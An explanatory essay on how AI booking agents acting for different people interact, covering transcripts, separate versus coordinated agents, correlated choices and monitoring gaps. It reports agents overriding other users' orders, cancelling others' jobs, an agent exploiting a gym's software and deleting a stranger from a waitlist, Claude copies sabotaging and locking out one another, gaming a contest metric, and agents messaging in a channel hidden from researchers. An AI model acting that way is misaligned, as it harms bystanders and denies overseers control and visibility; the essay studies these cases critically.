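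A transcript would help here too. The traveller could see how the hotel's representative introduced itself, and an instant reply to a long question at three in the morning would suggest software. But she could only be sure if the other side identified itself reliably. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers for this purpose, alongside monitoring and activity logs. When agents interact indirectly, there are no messages to examine, so if a seat has gone, the traveller can't tell whether a person or an agent took it.

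### Each company keeps its own records

Suppose a traveller arrives at her hotel at midnight and finds that her room has gone to someone else. Her agent had written "late arrival", and the hotel's agent had confirmed it. But the hotel's system stored this as a preference, and it released the room at six in the evening because she hadn't paid for a guarantee. None of the parties involved can see the whole sequence, because the agent's developer has the conversation, the booking platform has the reservation, and the hotel has the record of the release.

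Reid and colleagues describe a broken attribution chain, in which companies cannot join their records to reconstruct what happened. They also warn that two companies may use the same word, such as "deadline" or "authorised", with different meanings. Each agent then acts correctly on its own company's meaning, and neither company's log contains an error.

The transcript would let the traveller prove that the hotel's agent confirmed her late arrival, which might get her a refund. But it wouldn't tell her why the room was no longer available, and the hotel has good reasons not to show her its other guests' bookings.

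Several agents working for the same traveller can also leave her without an explanation of what went wrong. In an example from *Designing The Internet of Agents* (2025), a booking agent reserves a hotel, a budget agent cancels it for a cheaper one, and a calendar agent plans the trip around the first hotel. In this case, she could find the problem by reading a transcript from all three agents, because she is entitled to see all their records.

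A company may not know about every exchange even between its own agents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that agents in OpenAI's tests left one another messages in a channel the company's researchers did not know existed.

### Some harm shows only across many bookings

If spare holds raised the chance of finding a flight full from 5% to 8%, a traveller could not tell from any single refusal, because she would sometimes have found a flight full anyway. She would need about 480 bookings to tell the two rates apart with a standard statistical test. At four flights a year, that would take her 120 years, whereas a large airline receives that many bookings in less than a day.

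A complete transcript of one trip would not help her, because it would show that one flight was full but not whether full flights had become more common. Her agent's developer might not notice the change either. Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company sees everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they are part of. They propose shared monitoring that combines data from all the companies involved.

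Such monitoring is still at an early stage. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on groups of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), refers to "invisible" safety risks and acknowledges a lack of tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how such groups behave.

### The user sees one result and not the alternatives

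If an agent books a room for 140 euros when a better agent might have got it for 120, the user has no reason to suspect this, because the booking is correct and the price looks normal. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents bargained for people, the people who got worse deals did not notice.

The negotiation games show the same difficulty. An agent earned 13.7% more on average when its user took part than when it worked from written instructions. A user who gave only written instructions would never have learned what she missed, because only the researchers saw the same games run both ways.

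A transcript records what the agent did, so it leaves out the hotels it never contacted and the counter-offers it never made. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues include sources that an agent did not investigate in their list of things that are hard to review. The user could ask a second agent to search as well, which may be worth it for an expensive trip. But a second search would not reveal a problem that affects the whole market. If every hotel in Lisbon charges 20 euros more because of how their pricing agents react to one another, both searches will find the higher price.

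### What transcripts would show about the ten seats

The table shows what different people could learn from the records in the seat-holding example, where five agents hold two seats each and later release the spares.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a traveller who flew | The agent held two seats, bought one and released the other. | Someone else missed the flight because of the spare. |
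| Transcript of a traveller who did not | The agent searched and found no seats. | Five of the ten seats were spares. |
| All ten transcripts together | Five agents held all the seats while five others found none. | Whether another rule for holds would have worked better. |
| The airline's records for many flights | How often released seats stay empty, and how this changes when holds cost money. | Which unsuccessful searches came from people who really wanted to fly. |

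Both travellers' transcripts are accurate and complete. The traveller who flew would probably be pleased with hers, since her agent got her a choice of seats. The transcript of the traveller who missed the flight would be exactly the same if ten people had each bought one of the ten seats.

Even if the travellers learned about the spare holds, none of them would gain by changing their own instructions, because holding two seats is the better choice whatever the others do. This information helps only if it reaches someone who can change the rule for everyone.

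The airline could charge for second holds on some flights and compare those flights with the rest, which would reveal both the pattern and the better alternative. It would also recover the fares it loses on empty seats, so its interests here largely match the travellers'. Those interests would match less well if spare holds made flights look fuller and the airline's pricing software raised fares in response.

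### Travel agents and booking systems were opaque too

People have never seen much of how their travel is arranged. A travel agency's customer did not usually know what commission the agent earned or who else wanted the same room. AI agents could let people see more, because developers can design them to automatically keep detailed records of what they do, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes.

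This is a good argument against expecting users to supervise everything. For most bookings, a traveller needs the right ticket and someone who will take responsibility for mistakes, and she rarely wants to read a transcript.

When people made the bookings, someone could usually notice a strange pattern. A travel agent who kept finding flights full on Monday and half empty on Thursday could call the airline and ask why. If software handles both sides of a booking, there may be no one to notice. *Governing AI Agents* warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

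Older booking systems were easier to inspect because they mostly followed fixed rules that their owner could look up. What an AI agent does depends on its model, its tools, its user's instructions and the other agents it meets. Staufer and colleagues found that a developer often controls only some of these, so inspecting one company's product may not explain what happened with a particular flight booking.

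## Agents for different people that want the same booking

A traveller sees only the trip that her own agent booked, so she cannot tell whether the group would have done better with a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings by running the same bookings twice, once with a separate agent for each person and once with a single agent for everyone. The group did worse with separate agents in all four settings.

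The study covers 77 scenarios and five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Not every model ran in every setting. The coordinator is a single agent that serves all the users. The separate agents could message one another in the main version of each test, but not in a "silent" version. The researchers ran each scenario several times in each arrangement.

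A current model could do each task alone. The researchers then made money, time or appointments scarce, so that the users' requests competed but a sensible compromise was still possible. The table gives averages for Opus 5, then Sonnet 5.

| Setting | What the users share | What counts as success | Coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group orders and bookings (25 scenarios) | A food order with a spending cap, or a trip whose cost they split | The final order or booking honours one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |
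| Clinic (24) | A full appointment calendar | The urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| AI budget (25) | An overnight allowance for running AI models | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release (3) | Test machines needed before a deadline | Value of the finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |

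### Group orders and the rush to check out

In the first setting, which is the closest to everyday use, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people leave a dinner order, a restaurant reservation or a shared trip to their agents, and one person in each group has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues are working late and have a budget of $92 for dinner. One possible order costs $91.90 and gives three of them a main dish, but Darius gets only a salad and potatoes. If another agent swaps Darius's side dishes for a main, the order goes over budget and someone else has to give something up.

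Other users want to pay more than an even share of a trip's cost so that their friends pay less. Nine scenarios involve safety, such as one where a user has to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did, and agents that could not message each other rarely met it.

The separate agents usually passed the request on. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that checked out had been sent the request or was acting for the user who made it. But the request was in that agent's context (the text a model works from when it produces its next step) in only 47–67% of those runs. Messages in this simulation arrive as a new turn in the conversation, so an agent making a series of tool calls can check out before reading them. The final order met the request 56–68% of the time when the request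 was in context, and 19–36% of the time when it was not.

Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs with various changes to the ordering platform. The table shows how often the request was honoured in the repeated runs.

| Change to the platform | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only one lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No agent can check out while it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
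| The same block, plus notes on each person's items and a sign-off from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

These runs vary a lot by chance, and many failures disappear on a second try, so the first row serves as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages added about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference, probably because that agent can also check out too early.

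Unread messages are probably not the whole explanation, because even when the request was in context, separate agents honoured it less often than the Claude coordinators did. Agents also overrode one another, for example by removing an item that a user had asked for or adding one that she had declined. At least one such edit occurred in 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, and one Sonnet 5 run had 519. In 45% of the Opus 5 runs with an override, the agents had restored the request by checkout.

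The researchers also told the Claude agents to wait until everyone had something in the order and to leave another person's items alone unless that person's agent agreed. These rules raised the share of honoured requests to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. But even with the rules, more than 90% of the harmful edits to another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

Most of these failures look like miscoordination. If a traveller offers to pay extra and another agent resets everyone to equal shares, she does not get what she wanted and her friends pay more, even though everyone preferred the split she offered. A user who needs an early dinner may inconvenience the rest of the group, so that case is closer to a real clash of interests.

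In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support, which was misconduct regardless of what the other agents did. Opus 5 identified these claims, so it was judging some of its own runs, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ratings. They also did not establish that the overrides or unsupported claims caused the low scores.

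### Waiting for someone else to act

In the AI budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an allowance too small for all their jobs. Each agent learns from its user how urgent that user's jobs are, so the agents have to work out together whose jobs should run.

Many agents in the larger groups did nothing instead of competing for the budget. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in groups of four acted at least once, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen, or fewer than two agents. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger groups also scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with this inactivity, late starts and especially money spent on jobs that never finished.

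Some of the agents that did act stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. The GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because cancelling a job frees budget for a more valuable one. A good group total can therefore hide misconduct towards individual users.

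Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the Claude groups' scores at every group size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank the jobs by value, the groups of four and eight did better than with a coordinator. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams working for one principal, where a safety lead was also part of the best remedy. The clarity of roles may matter too. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents' attempts to adapt to one another failed more severely when their roles were partly clear than when they were fully clear or completely open.

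The software release setting had a similar problem. Four users each wanted a fix to a shared program approved before a deadline, but there was not enough time to test every fix. The coordinator handled the more valuable of two fixes first in 97–100% of pairs, while separate agents did so in 19–49%. In a small test, with five runs for each of three scenarios, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached about 97% of the best possible value, with or without a lead.

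Both settings involve conflict in the broad sense defined earlier. The users want different jobs done, and budget spent on an unfinished job could have helped one of them without hurting the others. But the agents mostly missed this benefit through inaction and poor ordering, and showed little sign of hard bargaining.

### When an agent is supposed to take someone's place

The clinic is the only setting where agents have to disadvantage a stranger. The calendar is full, so an agent with an urgent patient must move someone else's routine appointment, find that person a new slot and tell them about it. Between 17 and 52 agents contact the clinic during one morning, each acting for one caller.

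In half the scenarios, the patient gives all the facts about the urgency in one call. In the other half, the facts are spread over two to five calls, some of them from other people, such as a family member. The table shows the share of urgent patients who got a slot in time and whose displaced patient got a new slot.

| Model | All facts in one call: coordinator | All facts in one call: separate agents | Facts in pieces: coordinator | Facts in pieces: separate agents |
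|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Separate agents based on GPT-5.6-terra did practically as well as the coordinator when all the facts came in one call. When the facts came in pieces, every model did clearly worse with separate agents than with a coordinator.

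Letting agents message each other did not help much. Agents that could not message each other still shared the patients' notes, and for four of the five models they did at least as well as agents that could. For Opus 5, the agents without messaging did better, at 81.0% compared with 69.5% for those with it, on the runs the researchers could match.

Missing information was usually not the problem for Opus 5 either. In 80% of the cases where its agents failed an urgent patient whose facts had arrived in pieces, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of moving the routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department.

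The clinic's procedure called for agents to change strangers' appointments, which they should leave alone in most booking systems. The agents improved a lot once the researchers spelled this out. Under the strongest set of instructions, they had to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, act on information that came through another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. The researchers tried these instructions only on the separate agents, so a coordinator might have improved with them as well.

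These failures do not fit well into any of the three categories. They are not conflict in the strict sense, because the better schedule is worse for a routine patient who has to move. The agents gave too little weight to the clinic's priorities but did not break any rule on purpose, and clear instructions to each agent largely solved the problem.

### What the comparison with a coordinator leaves open

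A coordinator is a useful benchmark, but many groups could not use one. The coordinator in the dinner scenario could open every colleague's food and health notes. Colleagues might accept that for one evening, but strangers competing for a hotel room probably would not. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents with different principals, points out that such agents also cannot assume that the others are honest or follow the same policies.

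The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers built the tests. They used AI models to help write scenarios in which requests compete, so the results do not show how often real group bookings fail. The users in the dinner scenario were in meetings and had told their agents not to wait for them, but real colleagues might check the order and notice that someone's dinner was wrong. A platform that delivers messages while an agent is working might also prevent some early checkouts.

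The score for group bookings covers only one person's request, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the group was satisfied. The tests also take a lot of computation to repeat. Running 74 of the scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Even so, the direction of the result is fairly convincing, because separate agents did worse in four quite different settings and Paliskara and colleagues scored the main outcomes automatically from the simulation's records. The remedies that worked also suggest that separate agents can do well when a platform or a clear procedure does what a coordinator would otherwise do.

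### The stranger removed from a gym's waiting list

In 2026, an Australian named Andrew Bird asked his AI agent to book popular gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to book him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to Axios, Bird then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and the agent removed a stranger from the list.

ABC News in Australia reported the case on 10 August. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page lists the incident under 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months old when the story became public.

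Bird had asked for a better place but had not told the agent to remove anyone. *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) reports that the agent said it had been testing its capabilities. Such explanations are weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. When Bird asked the agent to put the other person back, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back" (ACS, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*).

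OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* quotes Bird's later description of the agent's tone on his blog: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." Bird works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, according to ACS, so he may have understood what his agent had done better than most users would.

This was misconduct by one agent rather than a failed negotiation, and the harm would have been the same whether the other gym member had used an agent or booked by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, classes the behaviour as specification gaming, meaning that an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). It advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when those actions may affect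 other users.

The argument that single-agent tests miss group harm is therefore weaker here. Before release, a developer could put one agent in a simulated booking system with a full class and a waiting list, and check whether it leaves the other names on the list alone.

If the stranger had also had an agent that would break the gym's rules, that agent might have detected the removal and removed the other agent's user in return. The two agents could have kept removing each other's users until the class began.

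### Agents with incompatible tasks in one workspace

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment similar to agents competing for the same booking. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on one program, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran this four-hour experiment 120 times with each model.

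Copies of every model consistently escalated the conflict. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the matter. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent shut the others out or never reached a settlement.

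The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and negotiated afterwards, so a truce at the end does not mean that the agents behaved well throughout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

The agents' agreements could also leave their users with less than they had asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. That agent won, and the others abandoned the tasks their users had given them. A user who returned after four hours would have found that her agent had agreed to this without asking her.

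The three sides were in conflict because only one language could win, but all of them would have been better off stopping early and asking a human to choose. The sabotage was also misconduct. The agents got in each other's way because their instructions were incompatible, but that does not justify sabotage, since a blocked agent can report the problem instead.

The 98% figure and the fights that preceded it show what happens once three agents have conflicting tasks, but not how often users create that situation. Anthropic chose tasks that could not all succeed, used identical models, and gave the agents hours to act on one another's work. It says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, so such conflicts do arise, but a booking agent normally has far less control over a seller's system. In other tests, agents cooperated too readily and kept prices high together, so Claude models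 do not fight in every setting.

### An assistant that reserves every restaurant in town

The agents in the gym and in Anthropic's workspace did things that their users would probably not have approved. But an assistant might break no rule by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. As in the seat-holding example, such bookings can leave people out when there are exactly enough places. With restaurants, this can happen even when there are twice as many tables as needed.

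Suppose a town has ten restaurants with 20 tables each, and 100 parties want to eat at eight. If each party's agent reserves one table, half of the 200 tables stay free. If each agent reserves two, everyone still gets a place. But if each agent tries to reserve a table at all ten restaurants, the first 20 agents take all 200 tables and the other 80 get none. The 20 parties with reservations then use one table each and release the other 180.

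The harm depends on when the agents release the tables. If users choose at lunchtime, other agents can book the freed tables within minutes, probably faster than people would. If users choose at a quarter to eight, most of the other parties will have made different plans and the restaurants will be left with empty tables, which makes the outcome a conflict.

No single restaurant would see anything odd, since each has 20 ordinary reservations from 20 different guests. A platform that takes bookings for all ten restaurants could notice that the same people have tables at all of them for eight o'clock, but an agent could spread its reservations over several platforms.

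*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar risk called "competitive resource overreach", in which individually rational agents ask for too much of a limited shared resource. The paper's example is computing power.

Restaurants have begun to complain about AI bookings, though it is unclear how much of the trouble comes from assistants that hold several tables. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated requests, around the time Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. Barmann (2026) wonders in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* whether someone booking by hand can still get a sought-after table in San Francisco.

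Simpler bots caused similar problems before AI agents were common. While New York was considering a law on the subject, the booking platform Resy wrote that bots and unauthorised resellers often led to no-shows and late cancellations. Resy was already closing accounts, cancelling suspicious reservations and blocking automated traffic. Those measures work against bots that behave unlike customers, but an assistant that books under its user's real name is harder to tell apart from the user.

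New York passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in 2024. The act requires third-party reservation sites to have a written agreement with a restaurant before they list its tables, and legislators in at least six other states have introduced similar bills (National Restaurant Association, 2025). In *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) questions whether the newer AI booking apps comply with New York's rules. The law was aimed at businesses that list and resell reservations. An assistant that books ten tables for its own user and cancels nine sells nothing, so a rule against resale may not cover it.

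## Similar agents that make the same choice

The assistants in the last example crowded out other diners because each reserved far more tables than it needed. Agents that reserve only one table each can cause a similar problem if they all choose the same restaurant. This is correlated choice, in which many agents make the same choice because they share a model or receive the same information.

Agents may make the same choice because they run on the same model. If a thousand people ask assistants built on one model for a good fish restaurant in Lisbon, many may get the same name, even though nobody sent the assistants a common message. Assistants built on different models can also choose alike if they use the same information. They may all pick the nine o'clock flight, for example, because a popular fare site lists it as the cheapest. Often both causes apply, since copies of one model tend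 to react to a message in the same way.

Making the same choice is useful when people want to meet, and harmless when there is plenty for everyone. It becomes harmful when each additional user makes an option worse for the others, as on a busy road or a flight with few cheap seats. The agents then do best if they choose differently, which is hard when they reason alike.

### How often copies of one model agree

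In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others learned that a reward depended on matching an unseen partner's answer, or on differing from it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
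|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The chance that two copies of a model make the same choice depends on how often the model gives each answer. If it answers Paris 70% of the time and Tokyo 30%, two copies agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An agent that picks at random among ten cities matches its partner 10% of the time, whichever of those cities the partner picks.

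The models did respond to the reward for differing, and their written reasoning mostly fitted the task. Many looked for an obscure answer, but two copies that do this can choose the same one. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in several open-weight models, whose copies did worse than the game-theoretic baseline when they had to choose different actions.

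### Two roads and fifty commuters

Naming the same city as someone else does no real harm. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a situation where making the same choice wastes time. Every morning, 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. They could not see one another's choices or exchange messages, so they interacted only through the traffic.

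If n of N commuters use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. That is about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 when half the commuters use it, and 100 when everyone does. If p is the share of commuters on one road, the mean travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

The squared term is zero when the commuters split evenly, so the lowest possible mean is 60 minutes. The mean rises as the split becomes more uneven, whichever road is busier.

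An even split is also a Nash equilibrium, because a commuter who switched would be the 26th on the other road and take 61.6 minutes. A 47:3 split is not an equilibrium, because the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes.

In the seat-holding example, an agent that held only one seat made its own traveller worse off. Here, any of the 47 agents could save its user almost 69 minutes by leaving the crowded road, and the others on that road would benefit slightly too. Conflicting interests therefore cannot explain why the agents would stay there.

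### What one added sentence did

Each agent received its own travel times for the last five days and, depending on the condition, a daily broadcast that was the same for all 50 agents. Ezaki and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 60 simulated days.

| Daily broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 minutes |
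| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the agents moved back and forth between the roads together. In one run, they split 29:21 on the second day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next split was 2:48. Since they had received no common message, their matching choices came from one model reacting to similar experiences.

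The tip worked well because it happened to divide these agents almost evenly. With the warning added, about 96% of them chose the same road and stayed on it. Most of the reasons they gave were about other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations are weak evidence. The agents were warned that the emptier road would fill up, and it stayed empty because nearly all of them acted on that warning. When the researchers continued the ten runs to day 100, none of the groups changed this pattern.

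In groups of 20, warning only a minority of the agents shortened the mean travel time. It was 71 minutes when every agent received yesterday's travel times, 65 when five received the tip and warning instead, 80 when fifteen did, and 95 when all twenty did. About 70% of the agents that saw the travel times chose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of those that received the warning, so warning only five brought the share on that road closer to half. The tip without a warning did about as well in the larger groups.

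The effect also depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither stuck to one road. Both had mostly avoided the emptier road before the warning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna did much worse at its default reasoning setting. It stuck to one road in all ten runs, including the five without a warning.

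More reasoning therefore does not reliably fix the problem. The prompts may also have contributed to it, because they told all agents to consider how other drivers might react.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short travel times. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when given yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when given the tip and warning, close to the 62 minutes that 20 people would average by tossing coins.

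The people stayed near balance even though many had strong habits. Some nearly always took the emptier road and others nearly always avoided it, so their choices largely cancelled out. By contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents with the warning took the emptier road on fewer than one day in ten.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many. Eight groups played with each of three mixes of people and agents.

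| Group | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

In the groups with 15 agents, 91% of the time the people took the road that the agents avoided. If all 15 agents use one road and all five people use the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, which is close to what happened.

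Five agents did as well as the people around them, so a small trial would have missed the problem. The same behaviour led to longer travel times only once agents were common. Users would then lose time by delegating, at least if the times in the game stood for their own commutes. This loss doesn't show in the group average, because the average was lower with five people and 15 agents than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group.

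### An idle server beside a busy one

Correlated choices can waste capacity even without a misleading forecast. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) describes agents that received correct and useful information. Each agent had one computing job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable.

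After a reminder of the rules, no Claude Haiku 5.5 agent tried server A, even though it had recovered. When the agents saw a record of one successful request there, they all chose it.

By then nine jobs remained and there was time for one more attempt. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so eight could finish. When all nine agents chose A, only six jobs finished and B went unused. Each agent had a six-in-nine chance of success at A, but would certainly have succeeded if it alone had chosen B. Telling the Haiku agents that nine were left did not change their choice.

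Five models left capacity unused after they saw the record. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to server A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to the smaller server and finished only 4.88 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group received the same number or each received a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

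| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

This comparison separates the effect of shared information from that of the shared model unusually well, because the two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts, divided differently among the groups. Sol agents chose server A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when the numbers differed. The model and its overall preferences stayed the same, but the groups with different numbers finished about two more jobs.

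Sol seems to have applied a threshold to the number. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 but usually did when the number was higher. Giving every agent the same number therefore sent the whole group to the same server, sometimes the one that could process only two jobs. Haiku ignored the numbers, so giving agents different information helps only if the model uses it.

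The waste also depended on time and demand. With Haiku and Luna, it disappeared when only six jobs were left, or when agents that server A had turned away could try again.

### Two equally good flights and a shared fare tip

The same reasoning applies to air travel, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. A morning and an afternoon flight to Lisbon are equally good and go on sale at midnight. On each flight, the first 50 seats cost 100 euros and the rest cost 160. A hundred travellers have told their agents to order a ticket when the sale opens, and no agent can see the others' orders. All the agents receive the same report from a fare service that the afternoon flight was cheaper yesterday.

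If every agent follows the tip, 50 travellers pay 100 euros and 50 pay 160, an average of 130, while all the cheap morning seats remain unsold. If every agent expects the others to follow the tip, they all book the morning flight and pay the same average. In both cases, a single agent that chose the other flight would be sure to pay 100 euros. If the agents split evenly between the two flights, every traveller would pay 100 euros.

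Ordinary bookings are less vulnerable to this problem because agents usually see the current fare before paying. Once the cheap afternoon seats have gone, the next agent can see that the afternoon costs 160 euros and the morning 100, and choose the morning. The problem is most serious when many agents commit at the same moment or see out-of-date fares.

Price changes can reduce crowding, but users end up paying more. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents arranged truck deliveries for 30 simulated days, choosing among 20 carriers with limited capacity. On the first day, up to 76% of first choices went to a single carrier. That carrier had to reject most of these requests, and its price rose until agents chose other carriers. By the end of the month, the agents' choices were considerably more spread out, but the average price had risen by about 80%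 and the shippers' gain from each delivery had halved.

The researchers treat the first-day figure as an upper limit because all 50 agents used the same prompt template. Real companies would write different instructions and have different contracts.

### The flash crash as a comparison

The 2010 flash crash is the best-known case of automated systems worsening a problem by reacting in the same way. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start of the crash to one large investor, whose program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to recent trading volume, regardless of price.

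High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

When prices fell, many firms' automated systems paused, as their owners had set them to do after sharp price movements. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares briefly traded at one cent. This is the closest parallel to correlated choice, because systems with different owners reacted the same way to the same falling prices.

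The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their usual trading pattern during the crash. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel.

The crash therefore resembles the road experiment only in part. A very large order helped start the crash, while the commuting agents ran into trouble without any outside shock. The trading systems came from many firms and behaved differently, some selling and others withdrawing, whereas the agents on the road were copies of one model. Prices also began to recover after a five-second halt in futures trading, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A traveller who has missed a flight usually can't have the loss reversed.

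### Whether varied models would solve the problem

People may use different models, and there is good evidence that agents running on different models choose differently. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, when agents were rewarded for differing, copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time, compared with 8% for different models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very different market shares to the same products.

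*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that even users of the same algorithm have reasons to act differently. If every drug company used the same system to rank promising compounds, they would not all pursue the top one, since only one company can patent it. This is plausible for companies that have time to study their competitors, but less convincing for the commuting agents, which did not choose differently in 100 days even though doing so could have saved them over an hour.

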